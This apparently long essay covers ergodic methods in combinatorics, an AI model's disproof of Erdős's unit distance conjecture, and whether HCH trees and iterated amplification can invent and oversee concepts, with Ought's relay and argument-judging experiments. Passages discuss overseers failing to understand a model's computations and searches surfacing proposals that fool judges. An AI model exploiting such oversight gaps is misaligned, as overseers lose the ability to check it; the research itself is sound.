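The theorem for two terms goes back to Henri Poincaré, and its proof needs no layers. Suppose A has measure 0.3. Then A, A₁, A₂ and A₃ each have measure 0.3, for a total of 1.2, so they can't all fit into a space of measure 1 without overlapping. Two of them, say A₁ and A₃, must share a region of positive measure. Every point in that region is in A after one move and again two moves later. Since T preserves measure, A and A₂ overlap by the same amount.

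For whole numbers, this means that if E has density 0.3, then for at least one of the gaps 1, 2 and 3, a positive share of the members of E have another member at that distance. Any two numbers form a two-term progression, so the result is informative because it shows how often the same gap occurs.

Kra remarks that there seems to be no way to extend this argument to longer progressions. Seven regions of measure 0.3 add up to 2.1, so some points must lie in at least three of them. But counting does not force the three to be equally spaced. They might be A, A₁ and A₃, which gives m, m + 1 and m + 3.

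### What others did with the translation

The general form of this translation is called Furstenberg's correspondence principle. If some of the regions Aₙ overlap with positive measure, the matching shifts of E overlap with positive density. The principle is an interface because an ergodic theorist can prove that regions overlap without thinking about whole numbers, and someone else can turn the result into a statement about dense sets without knowing how the proof works.

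Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson soon used several commuting moves, one for each direction, to prove a version in higher dimensions. In a grid of points, every dense set contains an enlarged copy of any finite pattern, such as the corners of a square. In 1996 Vitaly Bergelson and Alexander Leibman proved a version in which the gaps are polynomials. For example, every dense set contains x, x + n² and x + 2n² for some x and some positive n. The theorem requires each polynomial to equal 0 at n = 0. Without this condition, the even numbers would be a counterexample, because no two of them differ by an odd number such as 2n + 1.

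According to *Ergodic Theory* (2007), the polynomial theorem then had no known proof outside ergodic theory, even for the pattern x, x + n, x + n². Sarah Peluse and Sean Prendiville have since proved that case by other methods, but *Finite field models in arithmetic combinatorics* (2023) still describes ergodic theory as the only way to prove the theorem in full. The translation also works in reverse. *An inverse of Furstenberg's correspondence principle and applications to nice recurrence* (2024) starts from a region in any measure-preserving system and constructs a matching set of whole numbers.

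The interface does not hide every detail of the construction behind it. A random set of density δ contains all of m, m + n and m + 2n for a share δ³ of the values of m. Bergelson, Bernard Host and Kra proved that in an ergodic system, one that T does not split into separate parts, some gap n always gives a share of almost δ³ or more. The analogous result holds for four terms but not for five. In non-ergodic systems, it fails even for three. Furstenberg's construction can produce a non-ergodic system, so anyone who wants to use this result has to check how the system was built. One version of the principle guarantees an ergodic system, but it measures density differently, and *Multiple recurrence and popular differences for polynomial patterns in rings of integers* (2021) notes that some results obtained this way have no easy finite counterpart. For three-term progressions, Ben Green proved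 the finite statement separately.

### Recovering the bounds

The finite version of Szemerédi's theorem raises the question of how large N(δ, k) has to be. Furstenberg's ergodic proof doesn't answer it, because the proof passes to a limit, which can lose information about rates. In *A quantitative ergodic theory proof of Szemerédi's theorem*, Tao calls the ergodic proof the shortest and most flexible one known, but notes that it gives no effective bounds, so he reworks it in finite terms to get some.

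Timothy Gowers had obtained much better bounds in 2001 by extending Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. Ordinary waves are enough to count three-term progressions but can miss patterns that matter for four terms. The squares of any four equally spaced numbers satisfy

a² − 3b² + 3c² − d² = 0

For 1, 2, 3 and 4 this is 1 − 12 + 27 − 16 = 0. A set chosen by the fractional part of n²√2 can therefore have an unusual number of four-term progressions even though it appears random under ordinary Fourier analysis. Ergodic theorists had found the same quadratic patterns when they studied averages over progressions, and Host and Kra adapted Gowers's way of detecting such patterns to ergodic theory. *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers* (2025) describes how Green and Tao used generalized quadratic patterns, called nilsequences, to improve the bound for four terms,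 and how James Leng, Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney extended the method to longer progressions. The two fields kept exchanging ideas, and the mathematicians who proved these bounds knew both.

For three terms, the latest improvement comes from Raghavan (2026), in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions*. By spring 2026 the best known upper limits on the share of the numbers from 1 to N that someone can pick without including a progression were as follows:

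| Terms in the progression | Upper limit on the share, up to constants | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | exp(−(log N)^b), for any b below 1/6 | Raghavan |
| 4 | 1/(log N)^c | Green and Tao |
| 5 or more | exp(−(log log N)^c) | Leng, Sah and Sawhney |

Here c is a small positive number that differs between rows and, in the last row, depends on the number of terms.

Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka had made the breakthrough for three terms in 2023 with the exponent 1/12, which Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask raised to 1/9. If N has about 434,000 digits, log N is about a million. Ignoring the constants, the exponent 1/12 then limits a set without a three-term progression to about 1 in 24 of the numbers up to N, 1/9 to 1 in 100, and 1/6 to 1 in 22,000. The largest known sets of this kind, which go back to Felix Behrend, correspond to the exponent 1/2 and would contain only about one number in 10^434,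 so the true maximum could still be far below the upper limit.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got slightly more than n pairs from a square grid. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, (0, 0) is at distance 5 from twelve other points, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−4, 3). Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes these distances 1. At distance 65 = 5 × 13 there are 36 such points, and at distance 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 there are 108. Each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 triples the count, but the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance. The number of pairs therefore grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above 0. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

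An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that contain roots of polynomials. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians.

We can describe Erdős's grid in those terms too. If we write the point (x, y) as x + yi, then 5 splits into the factors 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. Primes that split therefore give directions in which points can have neighbors. Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system, while the model used a fixed set of primes in a sequence of larger and larger number systems.

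In the simplified version, a single prime such as 101 is enough. It splits into f pairs of factors, where f can be as large as one likes. Choosing factors from the different pairs gives a number of directions that grows at least like uᶠ, for some u above 1. The number of points, n, also grows exponentially, roughly like Cᶠ. Each point then has about

uᶠ = n^(log u / log C)

neighbors, so the number of pairs is about n^(1+ε) with ε = log u / log C, which does not shrink as f grows. The price of larger systems is that other quantities grow too and could cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite towers of number systems that keep these quantities under control. With 101, ε comes out at about 6 × 10^(−38), which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

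### Why nobody had found it

Number theorists already had the tools. Hendrik Lenstra and others had used such towers to construct error-correcting codes, and later researchers used them to pack spheres. Bloom thinks people missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things together:

- spend a lot of time on the conjecture,
- seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős believed it,
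- expect other number systems to help, and
- know enough about towers of number systems to see that suitable ones exist.

The third was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Will Sawin explains that replacing the numbers x + yi with any other fixed system of the right kind just gives Erdős's bound again, so someone who tried a few systems would have concluded that the choice made no difference. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using families of systems whose size stayed bounded. He thought of letting the size grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

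Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had brought the same experts together a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's counterexample. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, and Wood had never heard of the problem. Daniel Litt suspects that specialization has kept mathematicians from finding good results elsewhere too.

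If Wood is right, experts could have done the work once they had the right request. Gowers suggests a way to measure how much that request must contain. He imagines the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct a proof. A hint of k bits saves an expert from trying 2ᵏ possibilities, so he rates a proof's difficulty at roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof after the hint. "Look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, though it deserves a higher rating because most people expected the opposite. Another hint would be to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and that the series for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would be much longer.

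By this measure, the obvious strategy for a tree of workers is to try every short hint at once. The second round of Ought's thought experiment has 10,000 copies, enough to try all 8,192 hints of 13 bits. The difficulty is t, because each copy has only fifteen minutes, and even an expert with the right hint would need far longer to determine whether the growing number systems could be made to work.

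### Connections between fields in Mathlib

Two famous cases don't show how common such connections are. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps the dependencies in Lean's main library, which had 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items in February 2026. Of the 8.4 million direct dependencies, 50.9 percent connect items in different namespaces, the groups that contributors create when they name things. Another 9.6 percent stay within a single file, 9.6 percent connect different files in the same namespace, and the rest lack the information needed to classify them.

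This does not mean that half of all proofs cross fields, because namespaces are much narrower than fields. There are more than 3,000 top-level namespaces, including separate ones for natural numbers, integers and sets. Lean also inserts 74.2 percent of the dependencies automatically, many of them on basic facts about equality or notation that mathematicians would not cite.

Li and colleagues had a program group the library's items by their dependencies, ignoring their names. Seven large groups contained 99 percent of the items. These groups correspond fairly well to traditional fields such as algebra, analysis and number theory, so the fields reflect logical structure as well as the way universities organize their departments. Category theory is the most self-contained, with 97 percent of its items in one group.

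Relatively few items connect the groups. Li and colleagues estimated how often each item lies on a shortest path between two others, and only 11 percent ever did in their sample. The real numbers ranked highest, followed by the function that builds them from Cauchy sequences. The real numbers can connect the work of analysts and algebraists because both rely on the same interface. But this network records only what finished proofs use, not the analogies and failed attempts that led to them. A similar network made before 1977 would have shown no path from ergodic theory to Szemerédi's theorem.

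### Workers who know every field

One could reply that the whole difficulty comes from human specialization. A language model was trained on texts about number theory, ergodic theory and geometry, so if every node in a tree is a copy of one model, it doesn't matter which node gets the question. The unit distance proof is good evidence for this, since the model produced it in one run without being told which field to try. Arul Shankar, who read the record of its reasoning, reports that it went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. The connection was also reusable. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin soon improved the construction and that he, Bloom and colleagues used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

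The model had other advantages besides broad knowledge. Tsimerman knew the relevant number theory and had even considered the right idea. He credits AI with being able to "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. This advantage depends on long, continuous work, so a node limited to fifteen minutes would lose it. The model could also pursue an unlikely idea because little would be lost if its time were wasted. Litt notes that the best autonomous results so far have come from running AI through lists of problems, and Wood warns that published successes leave out the times AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

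The model could extend a known connection, since Erdős had already used his grid to link unit distances to number theory. Furstenberg had to find the connection himself, and he could have known both fields well without seeing that a set of whole numbers could be treated as a moving system. Bloom thought some people in the area might be a little disappointed that the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, as a proof would probably have done. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not expect the relief to last, and guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions too.

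## Whether a tree of short-lived workers can invent a concept

Parnas found information hiding by connecting events that were months apart, which no worker in an HCH tree could do from memory. People have argued since 2016 about whether such a tree could still invent a new concept, and much of the argument depends on what the workers are allowed to do.

### What a node can do

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines the tree using a man called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so using it amounts to consulting another Hugh.

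In the basic version, a node works under these rules:

- It receives one question and nothing else about the problem.
- It has a fixed time, such as fifteen minutes or a day.
- During that time it can put questions to new nodes as often as it likes, and each answer comes back at once.
- Before its time runs out it must send back an answer, within whatever limits the designer sets on length and form.

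The node then disappears, along with anything it learned but left out of its answer.

Because the definition refers to itself, it can fail to determine an answer. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. Christiano concedes that when chains of questions can go on forever, more than one set of answers fits the definition, and some of them may be bad. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* avoids this by giving the first worker a budget of calls. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the budget to give it. To multiply 351 by 5,019, for example, the first worker could ask for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then add the two answers and 5,019 together.

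Ought reviews several ways to loosen the rules:

- **Pointers.** A message can contain a label that stands for some data, and the recipient can open it or pass it on unopened. Without pointers, nobody could even receive a list of a million items to sort.
- **Follow-up questions.** A worker can go back to a node it has already consulted. This is the main addition in Christiano's stronger version of HCH. With real people, Ought would give each follow-up to somebody new, who would rely on the earlier worker's notes.
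- **Lasting workspaces.** The notes on a question remain after somebody has answered it. Later workers can improve them, and each change marks the answers that depended on them as out of date.

Pointers let the workers imitate any computer, since each worker can carry out one step of a program and pass the result on. In principle they could simulate a mathematician thinking for years, but no worker would understand the resulting concept. Such a simulation would be useless for oversight, which needs people who understand what they approve. The interesting case is a tree in which each worker understands the step they take.

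### How iterated amplification imitates the tree

Nobody can hire an infinite tree of people. Christiano's training scheme, iterated amplification, teaches a model to imitate the tree one level at a time:

1. Train a first model to answer questions as a person working alone would.
2. Let the person answer harder questions with the help of copies of the model. The person splits each question, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. This step is amplification.
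3. Train a second model to give the combined answers directly, without splitting the question. This step is distillation.
4. Give the person the second model and repeat.

If the training worked perfectly, the first model would match a single worker, the second a tree with two levels, and so on. With ten subquestions to a question, the tenth model would match a tree of 1,111,111,111 workers, although the person would never deal with more than one question and ten answers at a time. The match covers only the answers, and *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* warns that a distilled model need not reason anything like the tree.

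The tree has plenty of total thinking time. Ten levels of workers, each with one day and ten queries, provide about a billion days of work, or three million years. A commenter called cousin_it asked what such a tree could do. Christiano guessed that if the workers could use pointers, they might get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical worker at each level would be doing.

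### The chessboard with two missing corners

Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighboring squares?

The obvious way to divide this question is to go through the squares row by row until reaching an empty one. The domino that covers it can extend right or down, so one node takes each possibility and continues in the same way. Each of the 31 dominoes allows at most two choices, so there are at most 2³¹ arrangements, or about 2.1 billion. A large enough tree would get through them and report that none works. On a 100-by-100 board, though, the same limit is 2^4,999, which has 1,505 digits. If the question is about boards of every size, the workers will never finish, because each arrangement they rule out belongs to one board.

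Coloring the squares in the usual chessboard pattern shows that dominoes can't cover the board. Every domino covers one dark square and one light square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. The same argument works for every board with an even number of rows and columns. On a board with an odd number of each, an odd number of squares remains, so dominoes can't cover them either.

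The workers' failed attempts contain a clue. Whenever a worker manages to place 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are the same color. The pattern also shows up on a board without colors if each square's row number is added to its column number. The missing corners have even sums, 2 and 16, and the two leftover squares always have odd sums. A node that receives only "no" from the two nodes below it can't detect this. Someone would have to ask for the positions of the leftover squares in many attempts and compare them. Reporting only yes or no is normally good information hiding, but here it hides those positions, which would have ended the search.

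Another proof needs no colors. The first row has seven squares. The dominoes that lie entirely within it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. Those fill an odd number of the second row's eight squares and leave an odd number to cover, so an odd number of dominoes must also stick down into the third row, and so on to the bottom. The number of vertical dominoes is therefore a sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. By the same argument applied to columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. A worker could start on this proof with the small question of how dominoes can be placed in the first row.

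### Being stuck as a sign of a missing concept

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) uses the problem of covering a chessboard with dominoes to distinguish two kinds of concept. An implicit concept changes which moves one tries first, like a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous. An explicit concept adds a new move, such as "count the colors", which even excellent instincts about where to put dominoes would not provide.

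His other main example is Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four pieces of land. People had failed to find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and each failure ruled out only one route. Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg the numbers were 5, 3, 3 and 3, so no such walk exists. Counting bridges this way takes seconds and answers the question for any other city too.

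On this account, a mathematician who is working well keeps asking side questions whose answers would change her confidence in the main conjecture. Sometimes she tries special cases and related conjectures for a long time and her confidence barely changes. Asvin G. takes this as a sign that she lacks the concepts needed to decompose the problem. If he is right, telling a stuck worker to split the problem further is bad advice, because she can't yet state the pieces that would help.

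The argument explains why dividing a problem into subquestions can fail even when every worker does good work. But people can be stuck for reasons other than lacking a concept. Mathematicians were stuck on the unit distance conjecture for eighty years, even though the number systems used to refute it had been in print for decades. The row-counting proof also weakens the chessboard example because it uses only the vocabulary of dominoes, although whoever finds it must think to ask whether numbers are odd or even.

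It is also unclear which worker would notice that the whole tree is stuck. One worker's fifteen minutes without progress would not show it. The evidence would be spread across thousands of short reports, and someone would have to be assigned to read them. Ought suggests a command that turns the record of the whole computation into data for other workers to examine. It adds that examining a large computation in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons that solving any complex problem that way is hard.

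### What it costs to send definitions

After somebody finds a useful concept, it still has to reach nodes that don't have it. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the workers have made k definitions, each of which uses the previous one twice. The first might be x times x, the second the first times itself, and so on. With everything written out, the kth definition contains 2ᵏ copies of x, which is 1,024 for the tenth and about a billion for the thirtieth. A dictionary of the definitions has only k entries. Suppose too that a message can hold 1,000 words, a definition takes 10 words, and the question itself takes 100:

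| What the message contains | Length in words | Definitions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with every definition written out | 2ᵏ | 9 |
| The question and the whole dictionary | 100 + 10k | 90 |
| The question and five properties of the last concept | 150 | any number |
| The question and a pointer to a shared dictionary | about 100 | any number |

Doubling the length of a message allows one more definition in the first row and a hundred more in the second.

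So a dictionary is enough to make deep concepts possible, but every new worker has to read it. In a tree of 10,000 workers, each one reads the same 90 definitions, whereas one long-lived mathematician would learn them once. A worker with fifteen minutes would have ten seconds for each definition and no time left for the question. The definitions would fit within the length limit, but a person can't learn 90 unfamiliar concepts that fast, so the time limit is likely to matter first.

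Sending only the properties of the last concept solves both problems as long as the worker needs nothing else. If those properties aren't enough, as Buzzard's group found with the universal property of localization, the worker needs definitions that nobody sent. With shared memory, a worker can look up the entries it turns out to need. Workers can also reuse one another's results. Another commenter on Christiano's post, Vaniver, pointed out that workers in separate branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times. Storing all answers in one place makes it easy to spot a lemma that many workers ask for, or a recurring phrase in their questions that may deserve a name. *Bolzano* (Grebík, Hubáček and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that works this way, keeping a knowledge base from one round of proof attempts to the next. But somebody has to keep the shared memory correct,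 and a worker can look up a concept only if it has some idea that the concept exists.

Mathlib closely resembles the dictionary in the illustration, since the expanded length of its items also doubles with each layer while their written length barely changes. Aksenov and colleagues estimate that a typical item is about 50 to 120 tokens long as written (a token is roughly a word or symbol). One result about vector bundles takes seven tokens and expands to about 10⁴⁸ primitive terms. The deepest items rest on about 300 layers, so a dictionary for one of them would take 15,000 to 36,000 tokens with just one entry per layer, and most items use several entries from a layer. That is far too much for a person to read with every fifteen-minute question. A current language model could read it, but would have to read it again for every node.

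Faster workers don't remove the need for definitions. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that even agents a billion times faster than people could not handle proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A billion is about 2³⁰, so in the illustration that much extra speed would allow thirty more layers of written-out definitions.

These measurements describe a finished library, in which somebody had already chosen the definitions. When Aksenov and colleagues expanded all the lemmas and counted only definition-like items as abbreviations, little of the compression remained. Workers would therefore have to share lemmas as well as concepts.

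### Ramanujan, budgets and the step nobody splits

Zhu's FAQ defends the idea that large insights are chains of small ones, but Zhu has also raised a well-known doubt about it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, was famous for reaching results he could not explain. Zhu saw no reason to expect that people could reproduce such intuitions by breaking their reasoning into explicit verbal steps. Mathematicians have been able to check most of Ramanujan's results using written steps, but none since has worked in his style.

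A famous story about Ramanujan is less mysterious than it sounds. A friend read him a magazine puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same sum. Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave the answer for streets of every length.

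If the house has number x and the street has n houses, the condition works out as x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

The fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must therefore be very close to √2. Number theorists get such fractions from the continued fraction for √2, and the ones that satisfy this equation are 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fraction 577/408 gives a street of 288 houses and house number 204.

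Each of these steps is small, and a mathematician who had spent years on such equations could see the whole sequence almost at once. Bruce Berndt, who worked through Ramanujan's notebooks, believed that Ramanujan had thought everything out. Ramanujan had recorded even his famous remark about 1729, the smallest number that is a sum of two positive cubes in two ways, years before he made it to G. H. Hardy. His insights may well divide into steps after the fact, but the years of practice that let him find those steps are harder to divide.

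Rafael Harth's *Intuition* develops this point into an objection. He argues that people credit intuition when they can't explain a result afterward, but that most of the brain's work is always hidden. Nobody can observe how they get from 5 × 8 to 40. Harth calls such abilities primitives. A chess master has primitives for judging positions, and Ramanujan had some for continued fractions. However finely an HCH tree divides a question, each node must still turn the answers it receives into its own answer, using whatever primitives the person already has.

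People acquire new primitives through long experience. A skill that takes 10,000 hours to learn would fill 40,000 fifteen-minute sessions, and a tree would give each session to a different worker. Harth accepts that one can start with an expert and that workers may pick up small abilities during a session, but he thinks the tree could not add much to the expert's stock of primitives.

Christiano has answered a similar objection about calculus. He argues that if people can write a theory down formally, they can distribute it among short-lived workers, and that intuition only gets people faster to results they could reach slowly by following the formal rules. This is plausible for using calculus but less helpful for inventing it, when there were no formal rules to distribute. "Slowly" could also mean a very long time. Zhu accepts very long times, estimating in an FAQ that a person with an IQ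 of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years. The estimate starts from 2,000 years for a person with an IQ of 180 and multiplies by 100 for each 20 points below that. The seventh round of delegation in Ought's thought experiment would by itself supply more than two billion years. But nobody has evidence for the factor of 100, and the estimate assumes that one person does all the work and remembers it.

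To oversee a system, the tree must also keep up with it. Christiano hoped that if a computation can be simulated in N steps, a tree with a budget of kN steps, for some modest k, can learn everything the computation "knows". Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about Christiano's plan, doubted this. Working out why a theorem prover's methods succeed is a different task from running it, and might require new theories about how to reason under uncertainty. If understanding took N² steps, k would have to be a thousand for a computation of a thousand steps and a million for one of a million steps, so no fixed k would be enough.

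One fallback is to treat any computation as suspect if the tree can't understand it within its budget. This might be safe, but the tree would then reject a machine like Ramanujan even when all its theorems were true.

### Asking for a definition and searching for one

A node can ask another to propose a definition, and the chessboard problem is an example of when this helps. Mathematicians who keep failing to construct something often look for an invariant, a quantity that no allowed move can change. A node with that habit might ask another to put a number on every square so that the two squares under any domino add up to 0. If one square gets 1, its neighbors must get −1, their neighbors must get 1, and the chessboard pattern follows. A full covering would make the numbers on the 62 squares add up to 0, but they add up to 2 or −2, so no full covering exists.

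Every step in that chain fits into fifteen minutes, which supports Zhu. But the request almost determines the coloring, since only two of the 2⁶² (about 4.6 billion billion) ways to color the squares with two colors make every domino cover one square of each color. The worker who made the request already had the habit of looking for invariants, presumably acquired from years of other problems, and Harth would call that habit a primitive.

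When no such habit narrows the search, a tree is more likely than a single node to find the right concept because it can try more approaches. Suppose one approach in a million leads to the right concept, and each node considers a hundred approaches chosen at random. A single node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the concept. The 10,100 copies in the first two rounds of Ought's thought experiment would together have about a 64 percent chance.

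That helps only if a node can recognize the right concept. This is easy in the chessboard puzzle, because a good coloring solves the problem, but most concepts have no such test. Aksenov and colleagues propose guiding AI agents toward statements that definitions shorten a great deal and toward short statements with long proofs. They also show that the second measure can mislead, because logicians can write short statements that are certain to have enormous proofs but that hardly anyone would find interesting. Asvin G. objects to judging concepts by compression at all, since the best ones, such as the idea of a graph that grew out of Euler's bridges, matter mainly for the new questions they let people ask. Nobody can count those questions when a definition is first proposed. Counting later results is also a weak guide, since 57 percent of the definitions in Mathlib have fewer than three theorems,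 according to Asher and Pellegrino.

Searching harder also makes it more likely that workers will find proposals that fool whoever judges them. Christiano considers this the main danger of replacing creative insight with a large search. He thinks a tree may be able to handle this danger because it can put far more work into judging than into searching, provided that people can divide the judging safely.

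### Storing a concept in the model

The objection about primitives applies to a tree whose workers never change, but in iterated amplification the model changes after every round. Suppose workers in one round need hundreds of subquestions to find colorings and other invariants. The next model learns to produce their answers directly, so a person using it can get an invariant by asking a single question. The model has in effect acquired a primitive that the person lacks.

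Asvin G. describes the same cycle in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its estimates of which moves were promising stayed fixed during a game, but the results of its searches improved them between games. He thinks this is enough for Go, where the legal moves never change, but not for mathematics, where the solver sometimes has to name something new in the middle of a problem. However, a model can write a definition as one of its answers, and training on such answers could make it better at proposing definitions.

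Storing a concept in a model makes oversight harder, because a person can read a definition in a shared dictionary but not an ability inside a neural network. If the person relies on a model's good judgment about invariants without being able to follow it, the scheme loses some of the explicit reasoning that made it attractive.

### Checking a concept that somebody else found

An overseer may not need to invent anything. If an AI system proposes the coloring, a person can check it by asking whether every domino covers one square of each color, whether the missing corners have the same color, and how many squares of each color remain. Three nodes could answer these questions independently and a fourth could combine the answers, without any of them having to think of coloring the board.

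Dirichlet's characters are another, larger example. A reader of Landau's textbook can use the construction of the characters to verify their four properties, then use those properties to check the rest of the proof. Both tasks are easy to split into parts, and the reader can do them without repeating the ninety years of work that led mathematicians to that list of properties.

The checkers do have to know what a definition means, which is why the liquid tensor team proved test facts about its Ext groups. An overseer would need similar tests for any concept an AI system invented, and would have to think of them without having seen the concept before.

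Mathematics is also a favorable case because a proof can establish that an object has the properties on its list. Suppose an AI system sorts chemical plants into types it devised and argues that plants of one type can't explode. A tree of workers could check that this conclusion follows from the type's stated properties, but somebody would have to inspect a particular plant to find out whether it has those properties. If the system can't say in words how it recognizes the type, the overseer again faces Dai's problem, which is that a computation can be much easier to run than to understand.

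## Experiments that split reasoning among people and models

Arguments about HCH rest largely on guesses about what a tree of workers would do. Ought looked for evidence by dividing real tasks among volunteers who knew little about one another's work. Other researchers have since divided much longer tasks among language models. Their results range from a million correct steps in a row to teams that do worse than a single model.

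### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that call for a short program. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a window for code. Every ten minutes a new player took over, until someone computed an answer that the website accepted. Unlike the nodes of an HCH tree, players could read the original problem and everything their predecessors had written, if they had time.

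One of the simpler puzzles asks in how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. It helps to define something more general. Let w(n, m) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of numbers no larger than m. Each such sum either contains an m or doesn't, so

w(n, m) = w(n − m, m) + w(n, m − 1)

For n = 4 and m = 3 this gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the four sums are 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The answer to the puzzle is w(100, 99). Once someone has thought of limiting the largest number, a newcomer could program the rule in ten minutes without knowing its purpose.

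The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They played 288 turns over 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so it concluded that the relay was probably less efficient. However, it did not time people working alone on the same problems. The volunteers also had little practice, and 15 of the problems got five turns or fewer.

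In the longest relay, 41 players tried to write a program to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighboring digits always differ by 1. Their program recorded which digits had appeared so far. This was a good idea, because the only other thing it then had to track about a number was its last digit. The relay failed because one line of code left the first digit out of the record, and the program was too big for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

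A small test would probably have exposed the error. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program that forgets the first digit would miss it. A player could have run this test without understanding the code, but someone had to think to ask for it.

### Two accounts of the notes

A participant told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that the relay had gone badly. By this account, players used up their turns catching up and repeated one another's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

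Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own account. It fits the low success rate, but Ought also described the Prize Strings puzzle, in which players quickly built on earlier work and got the right answer. Since the players solved only four problems, "usually" can't refer to many cases.

Another player found that some documents ran to ten pages without a clear next step, and reading one could take the whole turn. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained request, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That request has a simple interface, since the test takes a whole number and returns yes or no. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, learned to divide a problem by first deciding what each piece of work should return.

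Before anyone played, the AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that on a 45-minute problem, the fifth person might ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave later players to program it. He also guessed that a harder problem would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, or over 1,500 turns. He was more hopeful about half-hour turns.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

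Checking an argument in pieces might be easier than solving a problem that way. Ought (2020) tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

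Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. Ought also tried showing judges the claim with quotations but no subclaims, and the claim alone:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
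| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are biased in the method's favor, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments separately for each row, after seeing the results. The judges disagreed widely, and two other rules gave accuracies of only 59 and 55 percent for the arguments with subclaims. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, but they cover only about fifty claims, which is too few to show whether subclaims helped.

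Requiring every step to pass keeps out false claims but also rejects many true ones. The arguments with subclaims averaged 4.2 steps. If judges approved each sound step 81 percent of the time, independently of the others, a sound argument would pass about 0.81^4.2 = 41 percent of the time, close to the actual 10 in 24. With another level of subclaims, an argument might have 14 steps, and only 5 percent of sound arguments would pass. Ought hoped that accuracy would rise with more levels, but that would require the smaller steps to be much easier to judge.

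Some mistakes came from relying on short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called the activists "kids" and "brats" to mean that they were immature adults, but the evidence of their age was scattered through the review, and no short quotation conveyed it. True claims can fail for the same reason, since two paragraphs may make it obvious that a reviewer liked a film even though no single sentence does. In other cases, judges didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

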